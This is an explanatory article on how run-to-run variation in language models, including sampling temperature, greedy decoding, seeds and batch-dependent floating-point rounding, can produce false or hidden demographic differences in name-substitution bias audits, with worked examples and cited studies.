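# Run-to-run variation in language models as a source of false demographic differences

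## Name-substitution tests and why a model's answer varies

A large language model continues a text one fragment at a time, and can be used to answer questions, sort job applications or suggest treatments for patients. To test whether its answers depend on a person's race or sex, researchers often use name substitution. They give the model the same case several times, changing only the person's name or demographic label, and compare its decisions. When the decisions differ, that change seems to be the cause, because the rest of the text is the same.

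A language model can return different decisions for exactly the same text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) twice gave a medical model an identical description of a patient with signs of heart damage, and it recommended intensive care only once. If the two copies had carried different names, the different recommendations would have looked like evidence of discrimination.

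### One case, two names

Suppose a researcher writes a case in which Greg rents a flat and promises his landlady that he will stay until the end of the year. In September a friend offers him a cheaper room and he leaves. The landlady, who had turned away another tenant because of his promise, loses three months' rent. The researcher asks the model whether Greg is to blame and allows two answers, *blame* or *no blame*. She then changes only the name, from Greg to Jamal, and asks again in a fresh conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second.

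The case is the story, and the prompt is the full text that the model receives. A run is one independent answer to one exact prompt, and the verdict is the decision that the researcher reads from that answer. Models do not always keep to the permitted answers, so *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) applies matching rules first and then uses another model to sort the refusals and invalid replies. Two runs have more ways to differ when more verdicts are permitted. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) allows five, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is".

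Keeping the rest of the text identical is easy when swapping a first name and harder when changing anything else. Changing gender, for example, also requires changing pronouns and family terms. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and had a model rewrite each one with men and women in the two roles. They checked 50 rewrites by hand and found that the narrator's gender was as intended in 92% of them. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, used a model to convert short sentences such as "Ethan deserves a big raise because Ethan brings in lots of clients", found errors, and reviewed 3,850 sentences by hand. An uncaught error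 is another cause of differences in the model's answers, and repeating the test does not remove it.

### From employers to language models

Name-substitution tests are older than language models. Researchers had for years sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two people are alike, and the actors knew what the study was for. Invented résumés avoid both problems. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 of them in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each one a distinctively white or distinctively African-American name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names.

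Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared callbacks for each advertisement. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white applicants, 3.5% favoured the African-American applicants, and the rest treated both alike, mostly by calling nobody. So even in a labour market with a clear racial gap, a fair number of individual comparisons went in the opposite direction, partly because the four résumés sent to each employer differed. The economists therefore tested whether the two shares were equal, and found that they were not.

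A researcher can't send an employer the same résumé twice to see whether his decision changes, because the second copy would reveal the experiment. A language model in a fresh conversation has no record of the earlier request, so the researcher can repeat the question many times. In *What's in a Name?*, an early version of the test for language models, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran every combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers in all, because a model's response to the same prompt can vary. They asked for numbers, such as an opening offer for a used bicycle or a starting salary, because they thought a yes-or-no answer might be too coarse to register a difference. Names associated with Black women drew the least favourable answers on average.

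Researchers still use name-substitution tests. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from six models that run on local hardware. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) trace this research from the employer studies to the present. They observe that few audits report how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

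### A verdict has a probability

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The sampler draws one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If the researcher asks for a verdict with no explanation, the result depends almost entirely on one draw, with perhaps an 80% chance of *blame*. If the model writes its reasons first, the verdict also depends on the earlier draws. An opening sentence about the landlady's lost rent makes *blame* more likely, while one about a tenant's freedom to move makes it less likely. In either case, a fixed prompt has some overall probability, p, of producing *blame*, and each run is one sample.

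Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, make this exact. Many differently worded answers amount to the same verdict, so the probability of the verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all of them:

$$p(\text{blame} \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the set of all token sequences that amount to *blame*, and $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces the sequence $s$. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length and several commercial providers do not release token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues instead estimate $p$ by running the prompt $M$ times and taking the share of runs that end in *blame*. With a single run, $M = 1$, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

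How far p lies from 0 or 1 depends on the case and the model. In Scherrer and colleagues' survey of 28 models, most firmly chose the sensible action when a pedestrian was crossing the road, and most were uncertain when a dying mother asked for help to end her life. Newer models tend to favor one answer more strongly. Sauter and Schirmer put dilemmas from the ambiguous half of that survey to 22 models, 60 times each across six wordings, and found that recent releases mostly leaned clearly toward keeping the moral rule.

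A model's answer to the same question can still vary from run to run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for a verdict on each of 2,939 Reddit disputes three times. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of disputes for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare dilemmas to 19 model configurations ten times each and found more variation on its five- and seven-point scales. The median model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

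The sampler takes its randomness from a number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same prompt, token probabilities and seed produce the same output, provided that the company serving the model honours the seed. Young and Matthews therefore pair their comparisons, running each patient identity on the same case and with the same seed as the reference patient. Pairing can remove some of the chance variation from a comparison, but it does not make the result typical, because another seed might have produced a different verdict from the same p.

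### An answer, a name, a group

If the model returns *no blame* for Greg and *blame* for Jamal, the researcher has so far learned only that the two answers differ.

To find out whether the name changes p, she needs to run each prompt many times. If *blame* comes up in 80 of 100 runs for Greg and 81 of 100 for Jamal, she has no evidence that the name matters in this case, even if the original pair of answers looked strikingly different.

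The claim that the group changes p is broader still, since Jamal is one name and the broken promise is one case. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, or call a famous person to mind (Salinas and colleagues left out "Denzel Washington" for that reason). Young and Matthews point out that a study with one name per group cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the group. In the résumé study, callback rates for African-American women's names ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, while the rate for Emily, a white name, was 7.9%. A study of Emily and Ebony alone would have reported the reverse of the overall finding. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent only about 200 résumés under each female name, and they warned that chance alone could produce such a spread.

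Researchers who pool many cases report either a flip rate or a signed difference. A pair of answers flips when the two verdicts differ, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. The signed difference is the rate of a verdict for one group minus its rate for the other. If only Jamal gets *blame* in 30 of 200 cases and only Greg gets it in another 30, the flip rate is 30% and the signed difference is zero.

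Sharma and colleagues report both the flip rate and the net effect. For the model Qwen-32B, changing one party's gender changed 19.1% of verdicts. Of those changes, 5,474 favoured women and 3,116 went against them, a net effect of 5.2 percentage points. Treating the 19.1% as the size of the tilt toward women would overstate it more than threefold. The changes that went against women may be chance, or they may be real effects of gender in particular quarrels. To tell which, a researcher also has to know the noise floor, the flip rate between runs of an identical prompt.

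### Ten cases with one run each

Suppose the researcher writes ten cases instead of one, and the name has no effect. In every case the probability of *blame* is 0.8 whether the name is Greg or Jamal. She runs each prompt once, which makes twenty runs.

In any one case, Jamal gets *blame* and Greg does not with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The opposite flip has the same probability, so the two verdicts differ with probability 0.32 and agree with probability 0.68. For the whole test:

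$$P(\text{at least one flip}) = 1 - 0.68^{10} \approx 0.98$$

$$P(\text{at least one flip against Jamal}) = 1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Even if the names make no difference to the model, a researcher who searches her ten pairs of answers for one in which it blamed Jamal and excused Greg will find one about four times in five. Such a pair is also persuasive, because the model usually gives a fluent justification for each answer.

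Comparing total verdicts is less likely to mislead than quoting individual examples, but only slightly when the test has ten cases. Run-to-run variation alone will make the number of *blame* verdicts differ between the two names in about 78% of such tests. In about 39%, the number will differ by two or more, which would be reported as a gap of at least 20 percentage points.

The figure of 0.8 describes a contested case, and models are surer than this about most things. Even at 0.98, though, about a third of ten-case tests would contain a flip. Adding cases does not eliminate flips, but it shrinks the signed difference as a share of the cases, because chance flips are equally likely to go either way and tend to cancel. One run per name can therefore be defensible in a large test. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a single run per condition is enough to test for an overall direction across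 independent cases, so long as the test records the direction of each flip.

The same luck can hide a real effect. Suppose the probability of *blame* is 0.8 for Jamal and 0.7 for Greg in all ten cases. Across a thousand tenants with each name, the Jamals would get about a hundred more *blame* verdicts. But with ten cases and one run per name, the two names would tie in about 18% of tests, and Greg would get more blame in about 22%. Roughly two researchers in five would therefore report no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. Counting the cases where the verdict flips between names would not reveal the effect either, because the expected number is 3.8 in ten, fewer than the 4.2 expected if both names had a probability of 0.7.

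## How temperature changes an apparent group difference

The examples so far have treated p, the probability of a verdict, as a fixed property of the prompt, but it also depends on the temperature, which the person running the model can sometimes choose. Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, makes the model take its most likely token at every step, so it gives nearly the same answer each time. This removes most of the noise from a test, but it can also make a trivial difference between the two names total or make a substantial one disappear.

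### From scores to probabilities

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains how a model scores each possible next token. The model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$. It also has a learned list of the same length, $w_i$, for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that token's score, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. The token lists are fixed after training, but changing "Greg" to "Jamal" in the text changes $h$, which can change every score.

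A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature $T$ dividing each score first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the model answers with a single token, and only *blame* and *no blame* have any real chance. The formula then depends on one number, the score gap $d$, which is the score of *blame* minus the score of *no blame*:

$$p(\text{blame}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d/T)}$$

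If the scores are equal, *blame* has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Otherwise the odds of *blame* are $\exp(d/T)$ to 1, so halving the temperature squares them. Odds of 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become 16 to 1 at 0.5 and about 1,000 to 1 at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the verdict with the higher score approaches 100%, however small its lead.

### The same name effect at four temperatures

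Suppose the two verdicts almost tie in the broken-promise case, with a score gap of 0.1 when the tenant is Jamal and −0.1 when he is Greg. In another case, where the tenant moves out owing a month's rent, *blame* is ahead for both names, by 2 for Jamal and 1 for Greg.

| Temperature | Broken promise: *blame* for Jamal / Greg | Difference | Unpaid rent: *blame* for Jamal / Greg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
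| 1 | 52.5% / 47.5% | 5 points | 88.1% / 73.1% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 55.0% / 45.0% | 10 points | 98.2% / 88.1% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 62.2% / 37.8% | 24 points | over 99.9% / 99.3% | under 1 point |
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 100% / 100% | none |

The name affects the scores five times as much in the unpaid-rent case as in the broken-promise case. At a temperature of 1, the unpaid-rent case also has the larger difference in verdicts. The two differences are equal at 0.5, and below that the broken-promise case has the larger one. A researcher using greedy decoding would report complete discrimination in the broken-promise case and none in the unpaid-rent case.

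The noise does not fall in proportion to the temperature either. In the broken-promise case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the noise floor only from 50% to 47%, because 0.2 is still large compared with the score gap of 0.1. At a temperature of zero, there is no noise. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would therefore make the gap between the names almost five times as wide while leaving individual verdicts nearly as unpredictable.

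Lowering the temperature would also hide the effect from the end of the last section, which ten cases often failed to reveal. In that example, the rate of *blame* was 80% for Jamal and 70% for Greg. If those are the rates at a temperature of 1, the ten-point difference shrinks to about one point at 0.2 and disappears at zero.

Greedy decoding always returns the verdict with the most support, even if that support is only 52.5%, while sampling picks a verdict at random, weighted by support. Other ways of making a model's answers more consistent have a similar effect to greedy decoding. If a researcher takes the majority verdict of five runs at a temperature of 1, the difference between the names grows from 5 points to about 9 in the broken-promise case and shrinks from 15 to 11 in the unpaid-rent case. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took majority votes over five runs of their medical model,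 the noise floor fell by 39%. A majority verdict accurately describes what users receive only if the deployed system also takes a majority vote.

A setting called top-p can also distort a difference. It restricts the sampler to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen share, such as 90%. If *blame* has a probability of 92% for Jamal and 88% for Greg, the sampler discards *no blame* for Jamal but keeps it for Greg. The rates of *blame* become 100% and 88%, so the difference grows from 4 points to 12.

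### Averaging over many cases

These distortions can cancel when a test has many cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, Greg's score gaps are spread evenly from −5 to 5, and the name Jamal adds 0.2 to each gap. Under greedy decoding, the verdict changes only in the 20 cases where Greg's gap lies between −0.2 and 0, which gives a signed difference of 2 percentage points. At a temperature of 1, the probability of *blame* rises slightly in nearly every case, and the average rise is also about 2 percentage points.

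This agreement depends on the gaps being evenly spread. If the researcher picked cases that are close calls for the model, with Greg's gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, the same effect of 0.2 produces a signed difference of 20 points under greedy decoding and about 5 at a temperature of 1. If she picked clear cases, with gaps between 1 and 3, greedy decoding shows no difference and a temperature of 1 shows about 2 points. The result of a greedy test therefore depends on both the strength of the name's effect and the number of near-ties in the researcher's collection.

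A researcher cannot tell from reading a collection of dilemmas whether they will divide a model, because the ones that divide people may not divide the model. For the recent models that leaned clearly to one side in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, greedy decoding is more likely to hide an effect than to inflate it.

### When the model reasons first

The two-verdict formula is exact only when the verdict is the first thing the model writes. If the model gives its reasons first, the verdict also depends on the tokens already sampled. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one early token can change the outcome. Given the same complaint, a customer-support system might ask a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the customer to a human in a third. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, the model handles each patient in five successive calls, and later prompts depend on what it did earlier.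 The variation in its last decisions therefore includes variation from its first.

With reasoning, the probability of *blame* is an average over all the texts $r$ that the model might write before its verdict:

$$p_T(\text{blame}) = \sum_r p_T(r)\, p_T(\text{blame} \mid r)$$

When a model reasons before giving a verdict, temperature affects the sampling of both the reasoning and the verdict. By the end of the reasoning, the score gap between the possible verdicts may be so large that temperature hardly affects which one is chosen. Variation between runs then comes mostly from differences in the reasoning.

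When several lines of reasoning lead to the same verdict, lowering the temperature can shift the verdict rate in the opposite direction from the one the two-verdict formula predicts. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model opens its answer about Greg with a tenant's freedom to move (40% of runs), the landlady's lost rent (35%) or the broken promise (25%). The first opening always leads to *no blame* and the other two always lead to *blame*, so Greg gets *blame* in 60% of runs. Suppose also, to simplify the arithmetic, that the model chooses its opening in a single draw. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely opening, the tenant's freedom, so the rate of *blame* falls to 54% at a temperature of 0.5, 38% at 0.2 and zero under greedy decoding. Starting from the same 60%, the two-verdict formula predicts a rise to 69%, 88% and 100%.

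Greedy decoding chooses the likeliest token at each step, but the verdict it reaches is not necessarily the model's most common one. Most sampled runs may end in a different verdict. A name can still change the greedy verdict. If "Jamal" makes the lost rent the likeliest opening, at 40%, and reduces the tenant's freedom to 35%, *blame* rises from 60% to only 65% at a temperature of 1, but from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding.

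A researcher also cannot correct for temperature afterwards, because the average above covers too many possible texts to add up. To measure the group difference at a given temperature, she has to run the test at that temperature.

### Which temperature to audit at

The main argument for auditing at temperature zero is that another researcher can run the same prompts and check the verdicts. One run per prompt is also nearly enough, so a large test needs fewer runs. If the output really is the same every time, a different verdict for Jamal must come from the change in the text rather than from chance.

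A difference that repeats at temperature zero may still have nothing to do with race, because in a near-tie, replacing "Greg" with "Brad" might also reverse the verdict. Identical requests at temperature zero also do not always return identical answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test five times at zero on four models that they ran locally. Three gave the same answers every time, and the noise floor of the fourth fell by 89%, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave varying answers. They measured the noise for a single reference description of each patient, so their comparison does not show whether temperature also changed the effect of a demographic label. They also point out that a model with a noise floor of zero can be consistently wrong.

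The argument for auditing a model at its deployed temperature is that the audit concerns the people affected by the model at that setting. If a landlords' association used the model at a temperature of 1, tenants called Jamal who owed rent would get *blame* 15 percentage points more often than tenants called Greg who owed rent, and an audit at a temperature of 0 would miss this difference.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against deterministic inference, in which a model always returns the same output for the same prompt. The paper responds to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that treats variation between responses to identical requests as a bug and has shown how to remove much of it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that a single fixed answer conceals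 this range. They report that testing with one deterministic run per prompt makes models look more reliable than they are and underestimates rare but dangerous outputs that appear only over many samples. Methods that improve reasoning by comparing several sampled attempts also work much less well when every attempt is the same.

Their experiments concern ability and safety rather than demographic differences, but the point about rare outputs also applies to the latter. Suppose that under sampling, a medical model refuses pain relief to 2% of patients in one group and 6% in another. These refusals may never appear under greedy decoding, in which case a researcher would miss the threefold difference.

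Joshi and colleagues want developers to aim for distributional reproducibility, meaning that individual answers may differ between repeated tests but their frequencies should stay the same. They concede that exact repetition is very useful for debugging and for "certain scientific audits". The two goals conflict less than their title suggests, because their definition of exact repetition needlessly rules out sampling. On a system that uses the seed it is given and repeats its calculations exactly, a researcher can run each prompt at a temperature of 1 with a hundred recorded seeds. The runs show how the verdicts vary, and another researcher can reproduce every one.

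Claims about what happens to users are better tested at the temperature the product uses, which can differ between products built on the same model. An older version of the programmers' reference from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a default temperature of 1.0. It recommends values closer to zero for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and closer to 1 for creative ones. An employer who followed that advice would screen job applicants at a temperature near zero. An audit of that employer should use the same setting, and a 100-point difference in a near-tie would then reflect what happens to applicants, because everyone in that position with the disfavored name would be turned down. That figure would not apply to a chatbot that samples its answers, and a difference that disappears at zero may still be present in the chatbot.

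When researchers don't know what temperature a deployed model uses, they can test at more than one and report each result separately. A group difference that has the same direction at temperatures 0 and 1 is harder to attribute to the decoding method.

### What auditors can still set

Companies have removed the temperature control from many of their newest commercial models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many of the likeliest tokens the sampler may consider). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm this. Setting any of the three to a non-default value produces an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still appears to accept them, since the notes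 describe how changing them affects its text.

Anthropic's own interface rejects a request for temperature zero on Opus 4.7, but through OpenRouter the request succeeds and the setting is "silently ignored". A researcher using OpenRouter could therefore collect thousands of sampled verdicts and publish them as a test at temperature zero. Anyone who then took each difference between names as repeatable would be making the error that the setting was supposed to prevent. The researcher could detect the problem by repeating some of the prompts, because the verdicts would vary about as much as they do at the default temperature.

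OpenAI's newer models have a setting for reasoning effort, which on some of them can be "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so researchers cannot choose a temperature for those two. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who asked GPT-5 nano for a temperature of 0.1 received an error stating that the model supported only the default value of 1.

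When reasoning is switched on, programmers also can't request log-probabilities from OpenAI's models. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. If a model answers in one token without reasoning, a researcher can calculate the score gap without repeated runs by subtracting the log-probability of *no blame* from that of *blame*. Even if she could do this after a piece of reasoning, she would learn little about the other paths the model might have taken.

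Some models always reason before giving a verdict. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's thinking, but they can adjust its depth through an effort setting. The default effort is medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. A researcher who compares the two models at their default settings therefore changes the effort as well as the model. Effort is not a substitute for temperature, because it changes how much the model writes before the verdict and no simple formula relates it to the odds. Like temperature, it belongs in the description of any audit.

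The change also makes audits of successive models harder to compare. If a researcher tested an older Claude model at temperature zero and then tests Opus 4.8 at its default, a name effect like the one in the unpaid-rent case would appear to grow from nothing to 15 points, even if both models gave the verdicts the same scores. For a fair comparison, she would have to rerun the older model at the default temperature, if the company still offers that model. Researchers who run open models on their own hardware, as Bhetwal and colleagues did with six of them, can still choose any temperature and measure a name's effect at several.

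## Why identical requests differ even at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so two runs of the same prompt can differ only if the scores change. On many hosted services, the scores change slightly from one request to the next, even though the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. This happens because the hardware adds numbers in a different order, and computers round after every addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

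### A sum that depends on its order

A token's score and most of the intermediate numbers that lead to it are sums of thousands of products. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c).

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score of *blame* is the sum of 9.00 and seven copies of 0.004. The exact total is 9.028. If one processor starts with 9.00 and adds the other numbers one at a time, it first gets 9.004, which it rounds to 9.00. Each later 0.004 is also lost to rounding, so the total is 9.00. Suppose instead that two processors add four numbers each. The first still gets 9.00, but the second adds only small numbers and gets 0.016. The combined total is 9.016, which rounds to 9.02. If the score of *no blame* is 9.01 in both cases, the model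 answers *no blame* when one processor does the sum and *blame* when two processors share it.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1 in one order and about 1.008 in another, while the 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total in both. Higher precision reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, summed them at high precision in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

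### How other people's requests change the sum

A company that serves a model processes many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of its graphics processors (GPUs). The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. When it is small, there may be fewer sums than cores, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This adds the same numbers in a different order, as with the two processors above.

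Horace He calls the missing property batch invariance, meaning that a request's result should not depend on which other requests the server computes with it. He shows the failure by multiplying one row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should make no difference, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Both calculations were repeatable, so rerunning the program gave the same discrepancy.

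Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same answers, but a user controls only one request in the set, so the service looks random to her. Ordinary processors, which have far fewer cores than a GPU, have the same problem. A popular explanation attributes the variation to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. That order can matter when each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, an operation called an atomic add. But according to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model typically uses no atomic adds when it generates text, and when He multiplied the same two tables on a GPU 1,000 times, all the results were identical.

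He quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the popular explanation, but their experiments fit his account just as well because they changed the batch size and hardware on purpose.

Batch size is the main cause, but anything else that changes how the software divides a sum can have the same effect. Servers often process a long prompt in several pieces, and they may store their work on the start of a prompt to reuse if another prompt starts the same way. A researcher who sends one case ten times may therefore get one answer computed from scratch and nine that reuse stored work.

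Server load can therefore confound a name-substitution test. If a researcher sends all her Greg prompts at midnight and all her Jamal prompts at noon, the server will tend to process the two sets in batches of different sizes. There is no reason to expect rounding to favour one name across many cases, but in a single near-tied case it could produce a difference that recurs whenever she keeps to the same timetable. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend sending prompts from all conditions in random order and recording the time of each request.

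### From a near-tie to a different text

Most of these shifts have no effect, because the most probable token is too far ahead for a rounding error to change which token is chosen. The output can change when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues compare two answers that a model gave to the same question under greedy decoding, at the point where the texts diverge. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

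The formula from the last section turns these probabilities into score gaps. In the first answer, "know" leads by about 0.125. In the second, "have" leads by practically zero. The gap therefore shifts by about 0.125, which is exactly one rounding step for a BF16 number between 16 and 32, so a single rounding in the other direction would be enough to cause the shift.

In the broken-promise case, *blame* led by 0.1 for Jamal and trailed by 0.1 for Greg, and greedy decoding made this slight name effect look total. A shift of 0.125 could reverse either verdict. Greedy decoding therefore exaggerates name effects most in the same cases where verdicts are most likely to change on a busy server.

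Once one token differs, the rest of the text can too. Horace He tested how far this goes by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba. He asked for 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When he replaced the standard software with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

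### Changed words and changed verdicts

No text in He's test made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two texts picked at random would differ somewhere at least 92% of the time. But these differences need not change an audit's verdicts. Because Queens is part of New York City, a researcher who had asked only whether Feynman was born in New York would have recorded the same verdict all 1,000 times. The number of distinct texts is therefore a poor measure of the noise floor, which depends on how often verdicts differ.

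The two are related through the length of the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes any given token with a probability of one in a thousand. If the model gives its verdict in a single token, the verdict changes 0.1% of the time. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance that the text diverges somewhere is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Most divergences will be as harmless as the one about Queens. But if one in ten leads to the other verdict, the verdict changes about 6% of the time, roughly sixty times as often as without reasoning. These numbers are not a forecast, because real tokens are not all equally likely to change and a long answer can diverge and still reach the same conclusion. They do explain why a model that reasons at length can be less repeatable at temperature zero than one that answers immediately.

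Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in tests with right and wrong answers. They ran four small open models under greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason before answering, was the least stable. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. They describe this in their abstract as "up to 9% variation", which could be mistaken for the gap between the best and worst results. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points on the same problems.

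Much of the 9.15-point standard deviation comes from the small size of the test. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three points, and the standard deviation is just under three problems. On a collection of 500 mathematics problems, the same model varied by only about one point. Chance changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in a larger test. Two set-ups may also reach the same total by solving different problems, so a stable total can hide changes in individual answers.

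When Yuan and colleagues raised the numerical precision from BF16 to FP32, the variation on the competition problems disappeared, and on two larger sets it fell below 0.4 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues that found the same weakness in earlier models. Accuracy varied by up to fifteen points across repeated runs, even though the models were configured to be deterministic. That figure should not be used to estimate the noise in a current audit, because the models are now old and the study measured accuracy on a test rather than judgments about people.

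### Medical verdicts at temperature zero

Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, such as whether to admit the patient or refer them to a specialist. They ran four small models five times each at temperature zero on a laptop GPU. Three of them, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B, gave the same decisions every time. Llama's noise floor fell from 21.5% at its default settings to zero.

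The fourth model, Phi-3 Mini, fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. Bellibatlu and colleagues have no explanation for the remaining 2.7%. One possible cause is their own software, which retried a malformed answer once at a temperature of 0.2. At least four of Phi-3 Mini's calls returned malformed answers.

The hosted model whose answers still varied was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model tested in late September 2026 on the servers of Groq, which hosts other companies' models. It gave no malformed answers, but its answers differed in 22 of 960 comparisons, a noise floor of 2.3%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 16 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 5.2%. But a deterministic service would have produced no disagreements, so even one shows that this service was not deterministic.

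These 22 disagreements came from only four or five of the 96 decisions. Each decision was run five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. If one run differs from the other four, four pairs disagree, and if two differ from the other three, six pairs disagree. No other number of decisions gives a total of 22. The other decisions came out the same in all five runs, and the unstable ones all concerned referral or admission. A noise floor of 2.3% can therefore describe a service that gives the same answer every time on most cases and is close to a coin toss on a few.

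Groq's servers also returned 48 different system fingerprints over the 400 calls. A fingerprint is a code that identifies the configuration that handled a request. The calls seem to have reached many configurations, so differences in hardware or software may have contributed to the disagreements along with batch size. A customer cannot separate these causes.

Lowering the temperature still helped. At a temperature of 1, the same hosted model had a noise floor of 10.0%, and temperature zero reduced it by 76% among patients with complete results in both tests. The runs at a temperature of 1 took several hours, so the time of day may have affected the comparison. If the researcher from the earlier sections tested ten cases on a service with a floor of 2.3%, and the name had no effect, she would see at least one flip in about 21% of such tests, compared with 98% when every case had an 80% chance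 of *blame*. In a test of 1,000 cases she should expect about 23 flips, and she would attribute them all to the name if she believed that temperature zero had removed all chance.

### What a seed fixes

Many services accept a seed, which fixes only the random numbers used in sampling. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a seed can't prevent any of the differences described so far, though researchers often report one as though it made their results reproducible.

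At higher temperatures, fixing the seed reduces variation but does not eliminate it. Suppose the sampler answers *blame* whenever its random number is below the probability of *blame*, and the seed produces 0.7995. The verdict is *blame* if the probability is 0.800, but *no blame* if a different batch size lowers it to 0.799, even with the same seed and prompt. A random number rarely falls in so narrow a gap, but a long answer requires thousands of draws, which makes it more likely that at least one will.

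Batching can also interfere with the random numbers themselves. The standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software on which most of these systems run, is not repeatable when the batch changes, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. LMSYS develops SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and its engineers replaced this function with one that gives every token its own piece of noise:

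$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

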